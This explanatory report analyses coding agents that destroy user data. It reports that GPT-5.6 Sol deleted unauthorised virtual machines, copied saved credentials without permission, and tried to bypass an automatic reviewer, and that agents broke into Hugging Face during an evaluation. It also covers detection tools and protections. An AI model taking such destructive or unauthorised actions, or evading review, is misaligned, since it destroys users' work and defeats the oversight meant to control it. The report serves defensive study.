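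The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking and switching off monitoring systems. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has not observed any level 4 actions in Sol.

Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI shows the rates in a chart, and commentators quote different numbers from the card. Vaughan puts destructive behaviour at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the longest bar at 0.00251, or about one task in 400. Both could be right if the chart has separate bars for different kinds of level 3 behaviour, such as uploading private data.

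By Vaughan's figures, destructive behaviour occurs in only about one task in 5,300 with Sol, though that is about six times the rate with GPT-5.5. A developer who gives an agent 20 tasks on each of 250 working days would see it about once a year with Sol and once every six or seven years with GPT-5.5. A company with 1,000 such developers would see it nearly 1,000 times a year with Sol.

The sixfold difference may rest on very few cases. OpenAI's later simulation for GPT-6 Astra covered 54,218 tasks. If the one for Sol was about that size, 0.019% would be ten tasks and 0.003% one or two. Some of the difference could also come from the monitor. OpenAI notes in the card that Sol's chain of thought describes planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5's, which makes them easier to detect. However, OpenAI saw a similarly large increase when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol.

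The rates may not apply to users outside OpenAI. OpenAI's staff commonly run models at the highest reasoning settings, and OpenAI suspects that the added persistence at those settings explains part of Sol's behaviour. The monitor may also miss accidental errors like the `$HOME` deletions, because the chain of thought would look like that of a routine cleanup.

OpenAI gives one real example of a level 3 deletion. A user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared server), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it deleted material from machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone. The failed search had already shown that something was wrong before Sol deleted anything.

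### Whether newer models do better

OpenAI also tests whether a coding agent preserves changes that a user makes while the agent is working. It had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered such changes. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

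In a second, harder test, an agent must undo its own changes after a long session while keeping the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report scores on both tests. A perfect score is 1 in each column.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own changes perfectly | Keeps the user's work while undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
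| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | – |

The first three scores come from OwnYourAI's copy of an OpenAI table. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also quotes the rise from 66% to 76%.

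Models improved on the first test through GPT-5.5, but Sol did worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to Sol, because OpenAI gave the earlier models, but not Sol, extra instructions to be cautious. A more recent version of GPT-5.5, tested alongside Sol, scored only 0.88. When OpenAI counted only the runs in which the model also completed the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44.

Such improvements can be narrow. With its new training, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the first test, up from 0.76, but it did worse than its predecessor at undoing its own changes. Neither test covers deleting a home directory or a cloud volume. OpenAI also deliberately makes the tests difficult, so Sol's 0.83 doesn't mean that it destroys something in 17% of ordinary tasks.

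Astra appears to be safer than Sol. OpenAI says Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. OpenAI also built a test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. When given a difficult or impossible task in this test, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra never did. In the simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many high-severity flags as Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

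Astra may still behave destructively more often than GPT-5.5, even if it does so half as often as Sol. If destructive behaviour fell by the same proportion as the flags, it would occur in about 0.0095% of Astra's tasks, three times Vaughan's figure for GPT-5.5. This comparison is rough, because the flags also cover other misbehaviour and the two simulations used different tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that each new model is safer than all the earlier ones. OpenAI tested only its own models, so these results can't be used to compare its agents with other companies'.

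### Checking a command before it runs

Shan and colleagues found that most hallucinated tool calls depend on things a program can look up, such as whether a file exists. They built a detector, StateMirror, that looks them up before the harness runs the command. It uses no language model. In one run, an agent fixing a bug in Django proposed the command `python reproduce.py`, and the detector handled it as follows:

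1. It converted the proposed action into a standard form. Because the command runs a script, it also read the script's code from the disk.
2. It extracted the conditions φ(a) that it could identify. The script imported a module called `repro_app`, so one condition was importable(`repro_app`).
3. It checked each condition without changing anything on the machine. No module of that name existed.
4. It blocked the command and told the agent which condition was false.

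The agent created the missing code. Ten steps later, it tried to run tests from a file that didn't exist, received another warning, and found the project's real test script.

If StateMirror can't determine whether a condition holds, it allows the command. This reduces false alarms but lets some errors through. To measure both effects, Shan and colleagues ran the detector on 2,508 actions from four agents. Human reviewers had judged 1,401 of these to be hallucinated tool calls. StateMirror flagged 1,011 of them, along with 64 actions that were fine.

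Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of hallucinated calls that the detector finds:

precision = 1,011 ÷ (1,011 + 64) = 0.940

recall = 1,011 ÷ 1,401 = 0.722

F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.817

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A detector that gave only one warning, which was correct, would have perfect precision but an F1 of about 0.001 here. Qwen3.7 Plus, the best language model tested as a judge, had an F1 of 0.604 and took a median of almost 18 seconds per action. StateMirror took a median of 1.50 milliseconds, although its slowest check took nearly 12 seconds.

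More than half the actions in this test were hallucinated. The proportion is much smaller in ordinary use, so even a detector that rarely misjudges a valid command could give mostly false alarms. StateMirror's precision remained high in a more realistic trial, in which it checked 3,829 actions as an agent worked. It gave 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged commands then failed as predicted.

To measure how much time the warnings save, the researchers took 79 tasks in which StateMirror had detected a problem, returned the agent to that point, and let it continue with the detector blocking bad commands. The average time per task fell by 15.8%, from 739 to 623 seconds, and token use fell by 11.8%, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without the detector. Only 79 of the 475 runs were affected, so the time saving across all runs would be about 2.6% if the others took equally long.

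StateMirror is therefore good at preventing wasted steps, but most of the errors it catches would have produced a failure message anyway. It wouldn't have saved the architect's drawings, because the `build` folder existed. Developers could add useful conditions, such as requiring a folder to exist before an agent moves files into it. A harness could also make the agent state which folder it expects to delete, then compare that with the path the shell will use. Shan and colleagues tested neither idea, and all their tasks involved fixing bugs in Python code.

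### Repairing old records

An agent that keeps notes between tasks can repeat the same mistake for weeks if one note is wrong. Blocking a bad command doesn't fix the note that led to it, so Peng and colleagues designed StateWise to correct the note as well.

Take their example of an agent that proposes a force push because a stored record wrongly lists the git branch as unprotected. StateWise changes or removes one record at a time and has the agent plan again with everything else the same. If the plan changes, the record matters to the decision. In their notation, a record r is decision-critical when

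P(T, I_r(S)) ≠ a

Here P is the planner, T is the task, S is the set of records the planner has retrieved, I_r(S) is the same set with record r altered, and a is the action the planner first proposed. Without the record about the branch, the agent no longer proposes a force push, so StateWise checks that record.

StateWise verifies facts about the machine with read-only commands and asks the developer about anything that depends on their wishes. It then saves the correction, keeps the old value as history, and has the agent plan again. In the example, the agent now opens a pull request. StateWise checks this action against the corrected records and the safety rules, and stops the agent if anything important remains unresolved.

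On 150 tasks with one false record each, the agent completed 93.3% correctly and safely with StateWise and 38.7% without it. With correct records and no StateWise, it completed 80.7%, so the extra planning and checking probably helped in addition to the repairs. The agent took no unsafe actions with StateWise, but with only 150 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

The method is less widely useful than these results might suggest. It needs extra planning runs for each suspicious action, which use time and tokens, and it looks for errors in stored records. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and a guess made on the spot may not correspond to any record that StateWise could repair.

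### Training agents to predict results

Another approach is to train the model to predict what its next command will do. Before each action, the model in *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) wrote a one-sentence summary of the current situation, a prediction of the result, and a decision on whether to trust that prediction. The harness then ran the command and compared the result with the prediction.

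During training, the model earned a reward α for trusting a correct prediction and paid a penalty γ for trusting a wrong one. The researchers set the penalty with a target accuracy q*:

γ = α × q* ÷ (1 − q*)

For example, if α is 1 and q* is 0.8, then γ is 4. A prediction with a 90% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so the model gains by trusting it. At 70%, the expected reward is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. The model also gets a small fixed penalty whenever it declines to trust a prediction, so it can't avoid all penalties by declining every time.

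After training, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B solved 57.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 25.0%. Most of this gain came from ordinary training on coding tasks, since a matched model trained without predictions scored only 6.2 percentage points lower. Prediction accuracy rose from 44% to 69%.

The trained model can also use its predictions to choose between commands. When it predicts that a command will fail, or has low confidence in its prediction, it generates several alternatives and runs the one with the best predicted result. This used about 31% more tokens for a smaller version of the model.

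In Ge and colleagues' method, the model predicts only whether a test will pass and whether a command will finish without an error. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually finishes without an error, so the model could predict its result correctly and still destroy the user's files. The method could help prevent this only if the model also predicted which files would change.

### Why "never delete" is a weak protection

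Many users try to prevent deletions by writing a rule into the agent's instructions. A rule takes almost no effort to add and can help, but in the experiment with emails, the agent still made unauthorised deletions in 13 of 100 sessions after the researchers repeated the instruction.

An agent can also break a rule it is trying to follow if it has a false belief about the system. Suppose Ana tells her agent never to delete her personal files. The agent wants to remove a temporary folder and wrongly believes that `$HOME` points there, so it concludes that `rm -rf "$HOME"` complies with her rule. If the operating system denies the agent permission to change anything in her home directory, the command fails regardless of what the agent believes.

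A user's rule against all deletions would need exceptions, because agents often have to remove old code and temporary files. The agent would then have to judge which exceptions apply. According to OpenAI, models may also treat an action as allowed unless someone has explicitly prohibited it, and few people can list every deletion they would object to.

Enforced limits also have gaps. A filter that blocks commands containing `rm -rf` won't stop a Python script that deletes the same folder. Limits on what an agent can access are stronger than filters on its commands, because they apply to every command and script. After the Sol deletions, OpenAI instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME` and strengthened the automated checks on dangerous deletion commands, according to 0dev.

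### Limiting what a mistake can destroy

The expected loss from destructive errors is

expected loss = N × p × L

The expected loss from destructive errors is the number of tasks, times the chance that a task includes such an error, times the average loss from each error. With 5,000 tasks a year, Vaughan's rate of 0.019% for Sol, and an invented average recovery time of 40 hours, a developer would lose 38 hours a year on average. Switching to a model with GPT-5.5's rate would cut this to 6 hours. Keeping Sol but having backups that reduced the recovery time to 5 hours would cut it to just under 5. Users can't change how a model was trained, but they can usually reduce the loss from each error.

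By default, OpenAI's sandbox for Codex blocks network access and keeps file edits inside the current project. These limits protect the user both when the agent makes a mistake and when it follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page. In 2025, OpenAI listed the deletion of every file on a computer as a possible result of such an attack.

Sandboxes also block some legitimate work. An agent may need the network to install a missing package, and OpenAI relaxed its original ban on network access in the cloud version of Codex after users asked for more flexibility. If a command fails in the sandbox on a user's own machine, the user can approve running it with full access, but must then decide whether to remove the protection while it is holding up the work. There is still little evidence that sandboxes prevent losses, and it consists mainly of the public complaints about Sol that Vaughan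 collected.

Narrow credentials, such as the token for web addresses that Crane needed, limit what an agent can do on remote services, much as a sandbox limits what it can do to files. Someone has to create and manage them, and the agent must not be able to find broader ones. In another case from OpenAI's monitoring, a user asked Sol to keep a data pipeline running. When a remote job couldn't read its files, Sol searched hidden folders for saved login details and copied them to the remote machine without permission.

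Separating production from staging lets an agent experiment on a copy. A company has to pay for the second system and keep it similar enough to the first for meaningful tests. The two systems also need separate credentials. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its agent found a token that worked on both systems.

Recoverable deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway delays deletion by 48 hours, and Apple's iCloud keeps deleted photos for 30 days. But the provider has to store data that customers think they have removed, and a business that must erase someone's personal data may have to wait or take an extra step. The delay also doesn't help if nobody notices the loss in time.

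An independent backup protects against the widest range of errors, if the agent's credentials can't delete it. It takes storage and some effort, and anything newer than the last copy is lost. With nightly backups, that is up to a day's work, or half a day on average. A single copy isn't enough, because an error can corrupt data unnoticed for weeks, and the next backup will overwrite the good copy. It also helps to practise restoring a backup, since Grigorev and Crane both discovered during an emergency that their backups weren't what they had expected.

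The evidence for these last four protections comes mainly from reconstructing accidents. It shows that they could have stopped particular losses, but not how much each one reduces losses in general.

### How carefully people read approval requests

An approval request stops a destructive command if the agent asks and the user understands the request and says no. OpenAI has measured how reliably agents that operate a computer's ordinary programs ask for confirmation. Its card gives Sol a score of 0.98 out of 1 for confirming financial transactions and 0.93 for general confirmations.

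Peng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that repeated confirmation requests can lead people to approve them out of habit, and that people may ignore poorly explained warnings. They give no figure for how often this happens among developers using coding agents.

Users can get into the habit of approving requests without reading them because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, and one request in 5,000 would destroy something important. The user will see a dangerous request about once every 50 working days. Someone who approves everything without reading it will save time and be right 4,999 times out of 5,000, but will also approve the destructive request.

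OpenAI advises people to supervise coding agents, particularly on long tasks. Transformer objects that users with little programming knowledge probably won't notice an overstep until the damage is done, and that capable agents are attractive because they need less supervision. Supervision by an experienced user can also fail. Grigorev teaches Terraform, and he was watching when a command deleted his database.

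Harnesses could make approval prompts more useful by showing fewer of them and naming the actual target. A user is much less likely to approve "Delete /Users/ana, which contains 214,000 files?" by mistake than `rm -rf "$HOME"`. An automatic reviewer can handle routine requests, but an agent may try to bypass it. Futurum Group reports that in OpenAI's simulation, Sol tried to bypass Codex's Auto-Review in 5% of cases, while Astra never tried.

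### The protections applied to four losses

The table below is this report's own assessment of what each protection would have done in four of the cases. It assumes that Gupta was right that Gemini CLI overwrote his files, and that Sol deleted home directories in the way Sottiaux described.

Some of the entries are less certain than others. A sandbox would have protected most of a Sol user's home directory, but `rm -rf "$HOME"` could still have deleted the project folder inside it, because the agent needs permission to change that folder. For PocketOS, a sandbox would have helped only if it blocked requests to Railway, and the agent may have needed those requests for its work in staging. An approval request would probably have prevented the deletion even if Crane couldn't tell which volume the code referred to, because he hadn't asked the agent to delete anything.

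| Protection | Gemini CLI | GPT-5.6 Sol | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule against deleting | Nothing: the agent was moving files | Probably nothing: the agent took the folder to be temporary | Nothing: Crane says such rules existed | Nothing: Lemkin had forbidden changes |
| Check that the target exists | Prevented, if it covered the destination folder | Nothing: the home directory existed | Nothing: the volume existed | Probably nothing: the database existed |
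| Sandbox limited to the project | Perhaps prevented, by refusing to move files out of the project | Reduced: the project itself was still at risk | Nothing, unless it blocked the network | Nothing, if the agent had access to the live database |
| Narrow credentials | Nothing | Nothing | Prevented | Prevented, if they excluded live data |
| Separate production and staging | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing without separate credentials | Prevented, if the agent could reach only the development copy |
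| Approval of destructive commands | Probably nothing: a move looks harmless | Perhaps prevented, if the request showed the real path | Probably prevented | Probably prevented |
| Recoverable deletion | Probably nothing: a recycle bin doesn't keep overwritten files | Reduced to a short interruption | Reduced to a short interruption | Reduced: the rollback worked, on Lemkin's account |
| Independent backup | Reduced to work since the last copy | Reduced to work since the last copy | Reduced: Railway had a copy, but recovery took two days | Reduced to data added since the last copy |
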